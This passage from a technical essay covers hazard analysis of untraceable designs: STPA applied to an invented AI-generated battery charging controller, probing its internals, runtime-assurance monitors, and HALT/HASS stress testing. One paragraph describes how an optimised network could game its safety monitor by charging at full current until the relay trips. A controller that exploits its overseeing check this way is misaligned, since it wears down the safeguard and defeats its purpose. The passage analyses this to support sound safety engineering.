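Two runs of Thompson's search from different random starting points would be independent in much the same sense as the students were. Both would use the same score and test tones. Since those tones had no gaps between them, a lost signal could be a hard input for both circuits. To get useful variety, an engineer would have to change the score, the test conditions or the type of hardware. Knight and Leveson note that hardware designers look for common failure modes and alter the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance. This is difficult with two designs that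 nobody can explain.

An engineer can still arrange the pair so that disagreement is safe. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in which two programs control the signals, and the lights turn red if the programs' results differ. Similarly, the stop control could run the motor only while both circuits output "run". A wrong "run" from one circuit would then be harmless. The machine would halt unnecessarily more often, since either circuit could stop it. But if a lost tone left both circuits at "run", the motor would keep going.

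## STPA with a controller whose internal model is unknown

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed from a theory of why accidents happen, covers accidents in which no part breaks. For example, if a lost tone leaves both evolved circuits at "run" and the machine injures somebody, an investigator will find no broken part, because both circuits did what they always do without a tone.

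In that theory, as Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain, a system is safe as long as something keeps it within certain constraints. For instance, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and air traffic controllers and pilots enforce that. An accident happens when the enforcement is inadequate. A broken part can cause this, and so can a command that suits a situation other than the real one. FMEA and fault trees follow chains of failures from part to part, which works if each part behaves the same on its own as it does in the whole system. That assumption failed for Thompson's unconnected cells.

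One of Leveson and Thomas's examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as it landed. Sensors on the legs signalled touchdown, but the legs also shook these sensors when unfolding during the descent. The software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though every component performed as designed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, traces the accident around the control loop. The shaking produced a touchdown signal, the signal changed the software's record from "in the air" to "on the ground", and the software then gave a command that would have been correct on the ground.

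The software's record of where the spacecraft was is an example of a process model, which is what a controller takes to be true of the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call the contents of a process model beliefs. In ordinary software, a belief is a stored value that an engineer can find and read.

STPA has four steps:

1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
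2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands that each controller gives and the feedback it receives.
3. For each command, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, meaning contexts in which the command leads to a hazard because it is given, missing, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
4. The analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could come about, or how a safe command could go wrong on its way.

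### A charging controller for a home battery

In this invented example, a home battery stores solar power in 16 lithium-ion cells, in a box with a fan. An AI system produced the charging controller by searching for a small neural network that stored as much energy as possible in a simulated battery, with a penalty whenever a simulated cell overheated. Reviewers can read every number in the network but cannot explain how it computes a charging current.

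The losses are a house fire and an injury. The hazard is that the battery contains a cell hotter than 60°C. Leveson and Thomas recommend wording a hazard as a state of the whole system. "The fan fails" would be wrong because it names one possible cause. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that no cell may exceed 60°C.

In the control structure, commands run down the left side and feedback runs up the right.

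```
              Householder
   charging   |         ^   charge level,
   mode       v         |   warnings
      Charging controller (AI-generated)
   current,   |         ^   voltage, current,
   fan on/off v         |   air temperature in the box
          Charger, fan and 16 cells
```

The analyst then takes the controller's two commands and looks for an unsafe control action of each type.

| Type | Unsafe control action |
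|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not turn on the fan while a charging cell is above 50°C |
| Given | The controller commands 50 amps while a cell is above 55°C |
| Mistimed | The controller turns on the fan more than five minutes after a charging cell passes 50°C |
| Wrong duration | The controller keeps charging after the cells are full |

To fill in this table, the analyst needed to know the controller's job, its commands and some facts about batteries. The table would be the same for a hand-written program or a person at a switch. Leveson and Thomas say that the context of an unsafe control action must be the true state of the system. An analyst can therefore write "while a cell is above 55°C" but not "when the controller underestimates the temperature", which describes a cause. They give this rule to keep causes out of the third step, but it also lets an analyst complete the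 step for an untraceable controller.

Each row also gives a testable requirement. The second row becomes "the controller must not command 50 amps while any cell is above 55°C", which an engineer can check with a battery, a heater and a thermometer.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete, but the analyst still has to identify the contexts in which each action is unsafe. Charging a lithium-ion cell below freezing can deposit metal inside it, which may later cause a short circuit. An analyst who didn't know that could work through all four types and never write "while a cell is below 0°C". A traceable controller would not close this gap, because the missing knowledge is about cells.

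### Where the fourth step breaks

The analyst writes loss scenarios by working back from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. For "the controller commands 50 amps while a cell is above 55°C", the list of causes might look like this.

| Where the cause lies | Scenario | What the analyst needs |
|---|---|---|
| Controller hardware | A memory fault freezes the command at 50 amps | General knowledge of chips |
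| Another controller | The householder selects "charge now" on a hot afternoon | The control structure |
| Feedback | The sensor sits by the air vent, far from the hottest cell | A drawing of the box |
| Process model | The controller takes the cell to be cooler than it is | The controller's estimate of cell temperature |
| Control algorithm | The controller has the right temperature and commands 50 amps anyway | The controller's rule for choosing a current |

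The analyst can also write scenarios in which the controller commands zero amps but a relay in the charger has welded shut. So most of the fourth step can still be done, and only the parts that involve the process model and the control algorithm are difficult.

With a conventional controller, the analyst could open the program and find the estimate. Since the sensor measures only the air in the box, the program might calculate the temperature of a cell as

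$$\hat T = T_{\text{air}} + c\,I^2,$$

where $I$ is the charging current in amps and $c$ is a constant for how much a cell heats up once its temperature has settled. For a new cell with the fan running, $c$ is 0.008, so a current of 50 amps adds 20°C. But a cell's internal resistance rises as it ages, and if the resistance doubles, so does $c$. When the air is at 30°C, the program then calculates 50°C for a cell that is really at 70°C. The analyst has found a loss scenario, "the constant is out of date", and it suggests remedies, such as measuring $c$ every year or putting a sensor on each cell.

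The neural network has no such line. It calculates

$$(I_t,\, \phi_t,\, h_t) = f(V_t,\, T_{\text{air},t},\, I_{t-1},\, m_t,\, h_{t-1}),$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $m$ is the charging mode, $\phi$ is the fan command, and $h$ is a list of numbers that the network carries from one moment to the next. The numbers in $h$ might together amount to an estimate of cell temperature. Or the network might follow a rule that involves no temperature, such as reducing the current whenever the voltage climbs quickly, because that happened to keep the simulated cells cool. In that case "the controller takes the cell to be cooler than it is" would be neither true nor false. An aged cell could still overheat, but the analyst would have no constant $c$ to bring ageing to mind.

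Every working controller arguably has a process model of some kind. Thomas lists four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, one of which is that the controller must "have (or contain)" a model of the system. Leveson and Thomas also apply the idea to PID controllers, a common type that combines the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They count the three tuning numbers as beliefs about how the controlled process responds. On that reading, the charging network's weights are a process model too. But this does not help the analyst complete the step, because nobody can compare thousands of weights with the measured response of a battery, as an engineer can with three tuning numbers.

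The disc in a kettle stores no estimate of the water's temperature either, but its designers assumed that boiling water always sends steam to it. An analyst can ask when that assumption would be false and find that steam may escape through an open lid instead. The assumption was part of the designers' process model, which the analyst could get from them or their documents. The charging network came out of a search, so it has no designer who could supply its process model.

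### Assuming that any command is possible

A cautious analyst can treat the network like any other component whose workings cannot be traced and check whether the rest of the battery prevents the hazard whatever command the network sends.

In the worst case, the cells are old and the controller leaves the fan off. Suppose $c$ is then 0.024 and the air in the box never exceeds 40°C. To keep every cell at or below 60°C, the current has to satisfy

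$$40 + 0.024\,I^2 \le 60 \quad\Rightarrow\quad I \le 28.9 \text{ amps}.$$

A charger that physically cannot deliver more than 28 amps would therefore prevent this kind of overheating, whatever the network did. But a full charge would take almost 80 per cent longer than at 50 amps, which could remove the reason for using an optimised controller.

This approach assumes that the analyst knows every command the controller can give and every way in which a command can heat a cell. The formula covers heat from the cell's resistance but not the extra heat from charging a full cell, so the battery also needs a separate voltage cut-off. An analyst who considers commands one at a time could also miss harmful sequences, such as switching the fan on and off every second, which would wear it out.

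The assumption also makes every unsafe control action equally possible, so it cannot help the maker decide which one to work on or how to improve the network.

### Reconstructing the missing model

An engineer can learn something about this particular controller by recording its inputs and commands and fitting a simpler description, called a behavioural model, to them. Records from 1,000 homes might yield a rule such as "above 38°C in the box, the current falls to 20 amps". The analyst can use this model much like the conventional program, and might notice that the rule does not depend on the age of the cells.

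The records have to cover the states that matter and separate causes that usually occur together. On summer afternoons the air is hot, the sun is strong and the battery is nearly full. If the network reduces the current then, the records do not show which of these conditions it is responding to. A bench test can separate them by feeding the network a temperature of 40°C and the voltage of an almost empty battery. Because the controller is software, the engineer can easily run millions of these tests.

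Even millions of tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible input sequences, which matter because the network has a memory and its output can depend on earlier inputs. Just three inputs with 20 levels each give 8,000 combinations at any moment and about $10^{39}$ sequences of ten moments. The engineer has to assume that the network responds to untested sequences much as it does to similar tested ones.

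*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of STPA around such experiments for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It leaves the first step of STPA unchanged, replaces the control structure with a division of the mission into phases, and looks for loss scenarios by disturbing the controller and watching what happens. The example is a small delivery drone in a forest, trained for 20 million time steps. Its flight has three phases: takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. The planned disturbances include wind of up to 40 miles an hour, sensor delays of up to five frames, and blocking up to half of the drone's field of view.

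The phases play the same part as design intent in a HAZOP, since people can say what each phase is for even though no part of the network corresponds to it. But the phases are tested separately, and the obstacle test starts the drone at a fixed distance from the obstacle, which could leave out any awkward speed or tilt carried over from the phase before. The loss scenarios are also weaker than ordinary ones. Senczyszyn and colleagues offer no formal guarantees, and say that they cannot fully interpret the network's decisions but can find statistical correlations between conditions and unsafe behaviour. If hard landings are more frequent in strong wind, the maker knows when to ground the drone, but not whether the cause is a poor estimate of its speed or a slow response to a good one. They recommend retraining with more wind and then repeating the analysis, because the retrained controller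 may behave differently in other ways.

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a survey with a new variant of the method, warns that the causes of a machine-learning failure can lie in the model's architecture, training or data. Observing failures in operation cannot fully reveal these causes. For the home battery, the simulator's specification might be the most informative document. If it shows that the simulated cells never aged, the analyst has a good candidate for a loss scenario without running the controller.

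Engineers can also look inside. They can run the network on a simulated battery, where the true temperature $T$ of each cell is known, and try to predict it from the network's internal numbers:

$$T \approx w \cdot h + b.$$

The engineer fits the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on one set of runs and checks the formula on another. If it predicts well, the internal numbers contain information about cell temperature. This method is called probing. Unlike Thompson and Layzell's attempts to route signals out of their chip, probing doesn't disturb the system under study, because a program can copy the numbers without changing them.

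A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use an estimate of cell temperature to choose its commands. Air temperature and current are enough to predict the temperature of a new cell, so the probe might succeed because $h$ carries copies of the inputs. The engineer should compare the probe's accuracy with that of a prediction from the inputs alone. The network might also contain an estimate that has no effect on its commands. To check, the engineer can change $h$ so that the estimate rises by 10°C and see whether the current falls. If it does, the analyst has something close to a real process model and can test it on simulated cells with twice the resistance.

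A failed probe is less informative than a successful one, because the network may have no estimate or may encode it in a form that a weighted sum cannot capture. The method also assumes that the simulator's temperatures are correct. If the AI system trained its network on the same simulator, the network and the simulator could be wrong about old cells in the same way.

### A monitor that can take over

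The remaining substitute is to enforce the safety constraint from outside the controller. In the Simplex architecture, a complicated controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a monitor switches to a simple backup controller before the system leaves the region that the backup can handle. Engineers need to understand only the monitor and the backup.

In the home battery, the simple controller could be a relay that stops the charging and starts the fan. The monitor needs a temperature sensor on each cell, because the sensor in the air is too indirect. It also has to act early enough. If a cell can heat up by at most $r$ degrees a minute, the monitor and relay take $d$ minutes to respond, and the cell's temperature rises by another $s$ degrees after the current stops, the highest safe switching point is

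$$T_{\text{switch}} = 60 - r\,d - s.$$

With $r = 2$, $d = 1.5$ and $s = 2$, that is 55°C. The calculation uses properties of the cells and the relay, and nothing about the network.

This approach suits a battery because switching it off is usually safe. A drone in flight cannot safely be switched off, so its simple controller would have to land it from any speed and tilt at which the monitor might hand over control. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) applies STPA to a neural-network controller with this general type of protection, called run-time assurance.

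The monitor is also a controller, so the analyst can apply STPA to it, and this time all four steps work. Its process model consists only of the assumption that each cell is as hot as its sensor indicates. That assumption is wrong if a sensor comes loose, so the monitor should open the relay when a reading is implausible. The relay could also fail to open because its contacts weld shut or the monitor loses power. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft whose smoke-clearing system depended on electrically operated valves. When a battery malfunctioned, the unit that powered the system also shut down, and smoke from the battery could not escape properly. The home battery's relay should therefore open by itself when the monitor has no power.

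Monitors can miss hazards that nobody wrote down. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that shields, which are safety wrappers that override dangerous actions, work for known hazards but struggle with behaviour that the designers did not anticipate. A monitor that detects hot cells would not prevent charging below freezing. It would also fail to protect against a short circuit inside a cell, because cutting off the charger does not stop the cell from heating itself.

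The network could also come to rely on the monitor. If the search ran with the monitor attached, the best-scoring network might be one that charges at full current until the relay opens. The relay would then operate many times a day instead of once a year, and its contacts would wear. The maker can guard against this by counting how often the monitor intervenes and running the search without it.

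Of the four substitutes, the monitor and the limit on current are the ones to rely on for safety, since neither depends on guesses about the network. Behavioural models and probes are more useful for finding out why the monitor keeps intervening.

### Objects that give no commands

STPA is much less useful when the untraceable design is a passive object. Suppose an optimisation program also designed the bracket that holds the battery to the garage wall, a web of struts whose individual purposes nobody can explain. Leveson and Thomas's method needs at least one controller, one command and one controlled process before an analyst can start looking for unsafe control actions. The bracket receives no feedback and gives no commands, so the four types of unsafe control action don't apply to it.

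The people who work on the bracket do give commands, so the analyst can put them in the control structure. An engineer tells the optimisation program which loads to consider, an installer tightens the bolts, and an inspector accepts or rejects each bracket. This analysis would find some hazards, such as the engineer leaving out the load from a child hanging on the battery, or the installer using three bolts instead of four. But it would not show which strut cracks first or how the load moves when it does.

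Leveson and Thomas interpret control broadly enough to include strong components, barriers and manufacturing procedures, so they could describe the bracket's strength as a form of control. Someone would still have to run a load test or a simulation to find out whether the bracket is strong enough.

They also say that a control structure does not usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close components are or how a fire spreads. This matters for the battery as well, because cell 8 sits between two others and could set them alight, but the diagram shows all 16 cells as one item at the bottom. An analyst would need a drawing of the box to notice this risk, and FMEA or HAZOP would be a more natural way to examine it. The Princeton chips and the microreactor block are also passive, although the pumps that feed the block have a controller that STPA could cover.

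### Applications to machine learning

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined how well STPA works on AI systems by applying it to three of them. The first uses linear regression to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second uses reinforcement learning to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, without a person approving each dose. The third is text-to-image software that artists use for storyboards. From this work they wrote the PHASE guideline (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

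They found that STPA's concepts and steps apply readily, with some adaptations. For example, they added privacy, creativity and diversity to the list of losses, and recommended drawing further losses from published lists of algorithmic harms. They drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, and many of the controllers were people or teams. One common loss scenario was missing feedback between the people who collect a dataset and the people who later train a model on it. In another, a doctor orders the wrong test because the warning system gives no understandable reason for its alarm. An analyst can find both scenarios without knowing what the model has learned.

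The model itself was harder to include in the analysis. Rismani and colleagues point out that developers choose a model's architecture and training data but do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what it learns. They say this limits how far an analyst can draw a system boundary around the model. They suggest recording changes in a model's latent representation (the internal numbers it converts its inputs into) as changes in the process model. For a reinforcement-learning system, they suggest treating the system's map of the environment as the process model and its reward model as the control algorithm.

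These suggestions label the process-model box without describing its contents. An analyst who writes "latent representation" there still cannot tell whether an insulin controller overestimates a patient's blood sugar after exercise. Many reinforcement-learning controllers also have no separate model of their environment. The reward shapes such a controller during training, but the finished controller usually does not use it when choosing a dose. The case studies are therefore good evidence that STPA works on the system around a model, but weak evidence that its fourth step works on the model itself.

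In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) argues that analysts can apply STPA to the system in which a model runs, even without considering the model's inner mechanisms. In his trial, STPA identified causal factors that an unstructured analysis might miss. Some additions were to be expected, because he compared his results with a published sketch of a safety argument that its authors had not meant to be exhaustive. He does not claim that only STPA could have found these factors.

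Critics may object that STPA is slow and expensive, but Mylius replies that a team can limit it to the hazards that worry it most. Critics may also object that it relies on judgement and produces no numbers. He replies that expert judgement may be the best available method when data are sparse and the potential harm is severe. That is reasonable for an event nobody has seen, but the charging controller is cheap to test, so its analyst can get a failure rate from trials as well as a list of loss scenarios.

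### Comparisons with FMEA and fault trees

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods did and many more, at much lower cost. They also report cases in which the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. They are promoting their own method, and they refer readers to workshop presentations for some of the evidence.

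*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) gives partial support. At the University of Stuttgart, 21 students in three groups of seven applied STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis to the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements than the other two methods but took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students rated the three methods about equally for ease of use, clarity and applicability. The extra time conflicts with the claim of lower cost, although the students were beginners and experienced analysts might be faster.

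Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also summarise an earlier comparison by Leveson and colleagues on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard aviation process, which includes both FMEA and fault trees, had omitted, especially hazards involving software and people. Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of a service. Fixing the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for the effort, but we cannot tell from it what the same engineers would have found with FMEA.

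The Stuttgart experiment measured effectiveness by counting requirements, and a longer list is not necessarily a better one. An analyst could replace "no cell may receive 50 amps above 55°C" with 16 requirements, one for each cell, and the battery would be no safer. Counting only distinct requirements removes plain repeats, but a trivial requirement still counts as much as one that would prevent a fire. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, 2025) used a language model to help with an STPA of an app that recommends walking trails. They listed 1,159 hazards, then merged similar ones to get 50. Leveson and Thomas suggest combining hazards once there are more than about seven to ten. One of the 50 is that the app lacks a central dashboard, which is more a missing feature than a dangerous state.

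More useful measures would be the share of identified risks that turn out to be real, which Taylor and colleagues called discrimination, and the share of later accidents that the analysts had foreseen. The cases in which only analysts using STPA found the cause of an undisclosed accident are the right kind of evidence, but readers can't judge them without knowing how many accidents the analysts missed and how many false alarms they raised.

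The Stuttgart students also had functional and design documents for all three systems, so their results provide little evidence about controllers that nobody can explain. Researchers could run a fairer test without much difficulty by training several charging networks on simulators with a known omission, such as cells that never age. Separate teams would then analyze the networks using STPA, FMEA or fault trees, and the researchers would count how many teams list the hazard caused by the omission.

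## Testing to failure and highly accelerated life testing

FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and STPA all begin with people reasoning about a design. When reviewers cannot trace how the design works, these methods tend to end with a list of things to test. Engineers can also start with testing, because they can see that a product has broken without understanding its mechanism. They put the product in a chamber and make the conditions harsher until it stops working.

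For electronics, the usual form of testing to failure is highly accelerated life testing (HALT), in which engineers look for failures by raising the stress until they occur. Gullo, in *Highly Accelerated Life Testing*, credits engineer Gregg Hobbs with pioneering and naming the method. Hobbs (2008), in *HALT and HASS the Accepted Quality and Reliability Paradigm*, dates the name to 1988 and says he had called the method "Design Ruggedization" for the previous 18 years. He contrasts it with compliance testing, in which a company tries to get a product through a fixed test so that production can start. In his experience, companies usually dismissed any failure in such a test as unusual or due to overstress.

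### Five steps in a chamber

Suppose a car radar contains a millimetre-wave chip like Princeton's, with a layout nobody can explain, and the maker specifies the radar for −40 to 85°C. The radar and its test results are invented, but the test chamber is typical. Slides from the testing company SGS describe a chamber that cools with liquid nitrogen, heats with hot air and shakes the product in every direction with pneumatic hammers. It covers −100 to 200°C and can change the temperature of a small sample by about 60°C a minute. Engineers measure the shaking in grms, a kind of average acceleration in multiples of gravity.

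At each step, the engineers wait until the radar reaches the chamber's temperature, then restart it and check its signal. They repair any damage before going on to the next kind of stress.

| Stress | How the engineers apply it | What happens to the radar |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | Down from room temperature in steps of 10°C | The signal drops out at −70°C and returns as the chamber warms |
| Heat | Up in steps of 10°C | The signal drops out at 120°C and returns on cooling; at 150°C a connector melts |
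| Rapid temperature change | Swings between −60 and 110°C | A solder joint cracks on the fourth swing |
| Vibration | Up in steps of 5 grms | A capacitor breaks off the board at 35 grms |
| Temperature and vibration together | The same swings on a shaking table | The signal drops out for half a second at −30°C and 20 grms |

Ansys' *Planning a HALT* distinguishes two limits for each stress. At the operating limit the product stops working but recovers when the stress falls, and at the destruct limit it needs a repair. For heat, the radar's operating limit is 120°C and its destruct limit is 150°C. According to *Explanation of the Stress Tests*, from the University of Maryland's CALCE, HALT standards typically set the later temperature swings to within 5 to 10°C of the operating limits, so the radar's swings stop at −60 and 110°C.

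The engineers then find out why each part failed, fix it and run the test again. If they glue the capacitor to the board, it might survive to 50 grms, and another part will become the weakest. They stop when further improvement would cost too much or the materials reach their physical limits.

The stresses in highly accelerated life testing (HALT) go far beyond those the product will meet in use. Electronic Design's *Optimize HALT Results With Best Practices* recommends testing from −40 to 140°C even if the product is specified for 0 to 40°C. It also recommends at least 60 grms of vibration, though many designers object to more than 20 grms for an office product. Hobbs would even use stresses that never occur in the real world, as long as they cause failures that can happen in actual use.

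### Screening the production line

A factory can build a good design badly, so many makers also run a shorter stress test, called highly accelerated stress screening (HASS), on the units they produce. Its settings are based on the HALT limits. Electronic Design's *MIL-HDBK-217 vs. HALT/HASS* describes two stages. A harsh stage, usually between the operating and destruct limits, turns hidden flaws into breaks. A gentler stage, between the specification and the operating limit, finds the breaks while the product is running. For the radar, the harsh stage might reach 135°C and the gentle one 100°C. Hobbs warns that engineers who skip the gentle stage and check the product without stress can expect to miss more than 90 per cent of the defects.

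Screening uses up part of every unit's life, including the good ones. Hobbs explains why this need not matter with a formula for fatigue, the gradual cracking of a material under repeated load:

$$D \approx n\,\sigma^{\beta},$$

where $D$ is the damage, $n$ the number of load cycles, $\sigma$ the stress, and $\beta$ an exponent between 8 and 12 for most materials under many small loads. Suppose a bubble in a solder joint doubles the stress around it. If $\beta$ is 10, damage builds up there $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as fast. The flawed joint can break when a sound one has used only 0.1 per cent of its life.

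The argument holds only if the places with the highest stress are flaws. Hobbs says they usually are, "if the design is proper". A search program might leave a sharp inside corner that doubles the stress as a bubble does, and that corner would be in every unit. The screen would then wear out good units. The maker can check for this, without understanding the design, by putting a few good units through the screen repeatedly until something breaks. If they survive 50 rounds, one round has probably done little harm.

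### Why a lifetime needs a mechanism

Accelerated life testing has almost the same name as HALT but a different purpose. Engineers run a part hot until it fails, then calculate how long it would last at its normal temperature. For failures that come from chemical change, they often use the Arrhenius formula,

$$t_{\text{use}} = t_{\text{test}}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right],$$

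where the temperatures are in kelvins and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $8.617\times10^{-5}$ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The activation energy, $E_a$, measures how strongly heat speeds up the process that causes the failure.

Suppose a part lasts 1,000 hours in a test at 125°C and will operate at 55°C. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, the Arrhenius exponent is 4.35 and the predicted life is about 78,000 hours, or nearly nine years. With 0.3 eV, the exponent is 1.87 and the predicted life is about 6,500 hours, or nine months. Both predictions use the same test result, so the engineer has to know which process made the part fail to choose between them.

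The engineer can avoid the question by testing at two temperatures and measuring $E_a$ from the results, but only if the same process causes the failure at every temperature. Here is an invented part that either of two processes can destroy.

| Hours until the process destroys the part | At 125°C | At 105°C | At 55°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A (0.7 eV) | 1,000 | 2,900 | 78,000 |
| Process B (0.3 eV) | 5,000 | 7,900 | 32,000 |

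At both test temperatures, process A destroys the part first, so the engineer measures an activation energy of 0.7 eV and predicts a life of 78,000 hours. In use, process B destroys the part after 32,000 hours. If reviewers cannot trace how a chip works, an engineer could still look up the processes that degrade its metal tracks, but would not know how much degradation the layout can take before the signal fails.

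Using the formula where it doesn't apply can also lead to bad fixes. Hobbs describes a product whose engineers followed the thinking of MIL-HDBK-217, an American military handbook that bases its predictions on the Arrhenius formula. They added cooling fans to make the product more reliable. The fans filled with lint and vibrated, the vibration caused more failures, and the engineers responded by adding more fans. Hobbs's solution was to go back to one fan and clean it occasionally.

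HALT does not predict lifetime, so it doesn't require guessing an activation energy. The National Academies' *Reliability Growth* (2015) says that HALT results are not meant for assessing reliability and that HALT is "not even a form of accelerated life testing". A draft standard from the Bureau of Indian Standards uses a better name for it, "highly accelerated limit tests".

*A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing*, from Sandia National Laboratories, notes proposals to use such tests to "demonstrate" reliability, and distinguishes this from their widely accepted use for finding weaknesses. Hobbs's own fatigue formula shows how uncertain a reliability figure derived from such a test would be. If the radar survives ten hours of vibration at twice the stress it will meet in a car, it has taken as much damage as it would in 2,560 hours of driving if $\beta$ is 8, or 40,960 hours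 if $\beta$ is 12.

### The judgements that HALT leaves to engineers

Engineers can break a product with Hobbs's method without understanding how it works, but they use what they know about the product to choose the stresses beforehand and, afterward, to decide which failures matter and design the repairs.

Temperature and vibration are the standard stresses because engineers know how circuit boards break. Ansys adds that knowing which parts or areas are of concern can help them decide how much stress to apply. Nobody knows which parts of the radar's untraceable chip to suspect. Layzell's evolved oscillator depended on electromagnetic signals from a nearby computer, and engineers who varied only heat and vibration would not have tested for that. Engineers testing the radar chip could instead list everything that crosses its boundary, as the HAZOP team did with the microreactor's ports, and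 vary each item. That means the supply voltage, the strength and frequency of the incoming signal, heat, vibration and nearby electromagnetic fields. The list is longer than a normal HALT plan, but an engineer can write it without knowing what any patch of metal does.

Deciding whether a failure matters is harder. *HALT & HASS Technology*, an overview from a seller of the tests, recommends acting only on failures that are likely in normal use, relatively easy to fix, or would make production screening more expensive. An engineer can ignore the melted connector because no car will heat the radar to 150°C. The cracked solder joint matters because years of smaller temperature swings can cause the same crack. Both decisions depend on knowing what happened. In a real test of a power supply, an output went into current limit after a restart at only 45°C. This would look alarming if the *NEVO600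 Halt report* did not attribute it to a known tolerance issue.

The radar's chip drops out at −70°C without any visible damage, so the engineers have to judge whether the dropout is relevant to normal use. A cold morning at −30°C is safe if the chip will always work normally down to −69°C, but if the limit rises as the chip ages, it might reach −30°C in a few years. Recording the signal at every step, instead of just "pass" or "fail", can help. If the signal weakens steadily from 0°C downwards, the engineers can see how much margin is left at each temperature, but if it vanishes without warning, they have nothing to extrapolate from. They still could not predict the effect of ageing, so they would have to treat the dropout as relevant or run the same cold test on aged chips.

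In an untraceable design, failures that cause permanent damage can be easier to handle than those that disappear when the stress is removed. A cracked track is visible under a microscope even if reviewers don't know what the track does.

The usual HALT loop breaks down at the repair step, because nobody knows what to change in the chip to prevent the dropout at −30°C and 20 grms, whereas the fix for a capacitor can be as simple as gluing it down. The makers could rerun the search with cold and vibration included in the score, but that would produce a new chip and they would have to repeat the whole test, just as a new design loses the clean test record behind a $3/n$ bound. Or they could keep the chip and add a small heater or a rubber mounting that halves the vibration. Engineers can analyse these ordinary parts, and repeating the combined test would show whether they work.

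Hobbs wants companies to keep a database of weaknesses so that later products avoid them. For the chip, they could record the conditions of the failure but not its cause. That record would still be useful because they could include the same conditions in the next search.

That dropout also shows a weakness in the idea of a limit, which is useful only if the product works everywhere short of it. The radar survived −60°C and 30 grms when the engineers applied the stresses one at a time, but it failed at −30°C and 20 grms together. Hobbs reports an experiment with 13 samples that had cracked solder joints. Each sample failed intermittently at only one combination of temperature and vibration, and the combination was different for all 13. He recommends sweeping through the combinations instead of raising the stresses in steps. Those were understood products with a common defect, and there is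 even less reason to expect an untraceable design to fail only beyond a limit.

### Results from people who sell the tests

Most of the published evidence for HALT comes from people with a commercial interest in it. Hobbs, who ran seminars on it, says that most of the companies with the best results don't publish them because the advantage over competitors is too valuable. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check unpublished results.

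Hobbs describes a comparison in which engineers used HALT on four units for a few weeks. They found 97 per cent of the problems that later appeared in a conventional life test, which ran 12 units day and night for 16 weeks. They missed only wear in a lead screw, which a technician had been greasing every evening without telling Hobbs. If that one problem was 3 per cent of the total, the life test found about 33. The comparison is fairer than most because the designers refused to fix anything until the life test confirmed the HALT failures, so both tests were of the same design. But it measures only how many real problems HALT found. A buyer would also want to know how many HALT failures never appeared in the life test, since fixing those costs money too.

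In another of Hobbs's cases, engineers removed 340 problems from an electromechanical product, and its average time between failures rose about a thousandfold to 55 years. The product wore out after five years, so the average was a poor guide to how long it would last. If failures came at a constant rate over those five years, about 91 per cent of units would have reached that point without failing.

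*Improving Product Reliability through HALT and HASS Testing*, on the site of HALT & HASS Systems Corporation, uses data from Chuck Laurenson of the manufacturer Parker Hannifin to break down defects by the stress that exposed them. All-axis vibration, applied in steps, exposed 43 per cent, and temperature and vibration together exposed another 31 per cent. The page concludes that engineers would have missed 74 per cent of the defects without these two tests. That goes too far, because a defect exposed by vibration might also have shown up under some other stress if the engineers had applied that first. The figures do suggest that a maker who only heats and cools a product will miss many defects.

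Less favorable numbers come from Tandem, which made fault-tolerant computers. Electronic Design's *Benefits and Costs of Overstress Testing* lists four faults from the late 1990s and the share of the original prototypes that had each one. If a fault is in a share $f$ of units, the chance that at least one of $n$ test units has it is $1-(1-f)^n$. The last column below applies this formula.

| Fault | Chance with one unit | Chance with four units | Units needed for a 95 per cent chance |
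|---|---|---|---|
| Bad memory chips | 43% | 89% | 6 |
| Cache fault | 15% | 48% | 19 |
| Cracked processor chip | 15% | 48% | 19 |
| Microcode fault | 2% | 8% | 149 |

These are only the chances that the chamber contains a faulty unit, and the stress still has to expose the fault. HALT commonly uses only a few units, and the power supply's test used one. Differences between units matter more for an untraceable design, because they can affect whether it works at all. Whitley and colleagues' evolved oscillator gave no output on two of the three other chips they tried, and HALT on the original chip alone could not have revealed that.

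### Corrosion, wear, rare states and misuse

A few days in a chamber is too short for some kinds of damage to develop. According to the National Academies, engineers usually leave humidity out of HALT because its effect on reliability takes a long time to assess, so a slowly corroding contact can pass. The lead screw shows the same problem with wear, although the technician's grease also contributed. The home battery's charging controller is dangerous once ageing has doubled the cells' resistance, and a week of heat and shaking would not safely age cells that much. Its maker could instead fit old cells before the test.

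More stress doesn't make rare states more common. If a radar's software mishandles two cars that cross at the same distance, it will do so at any temperature, and engineers will see the error only if their test signal includes two such cars. Shaking the computer that runs the charging network might break its connectors, but it wouldn't show how the network responds to an unusual sequence of voltages.

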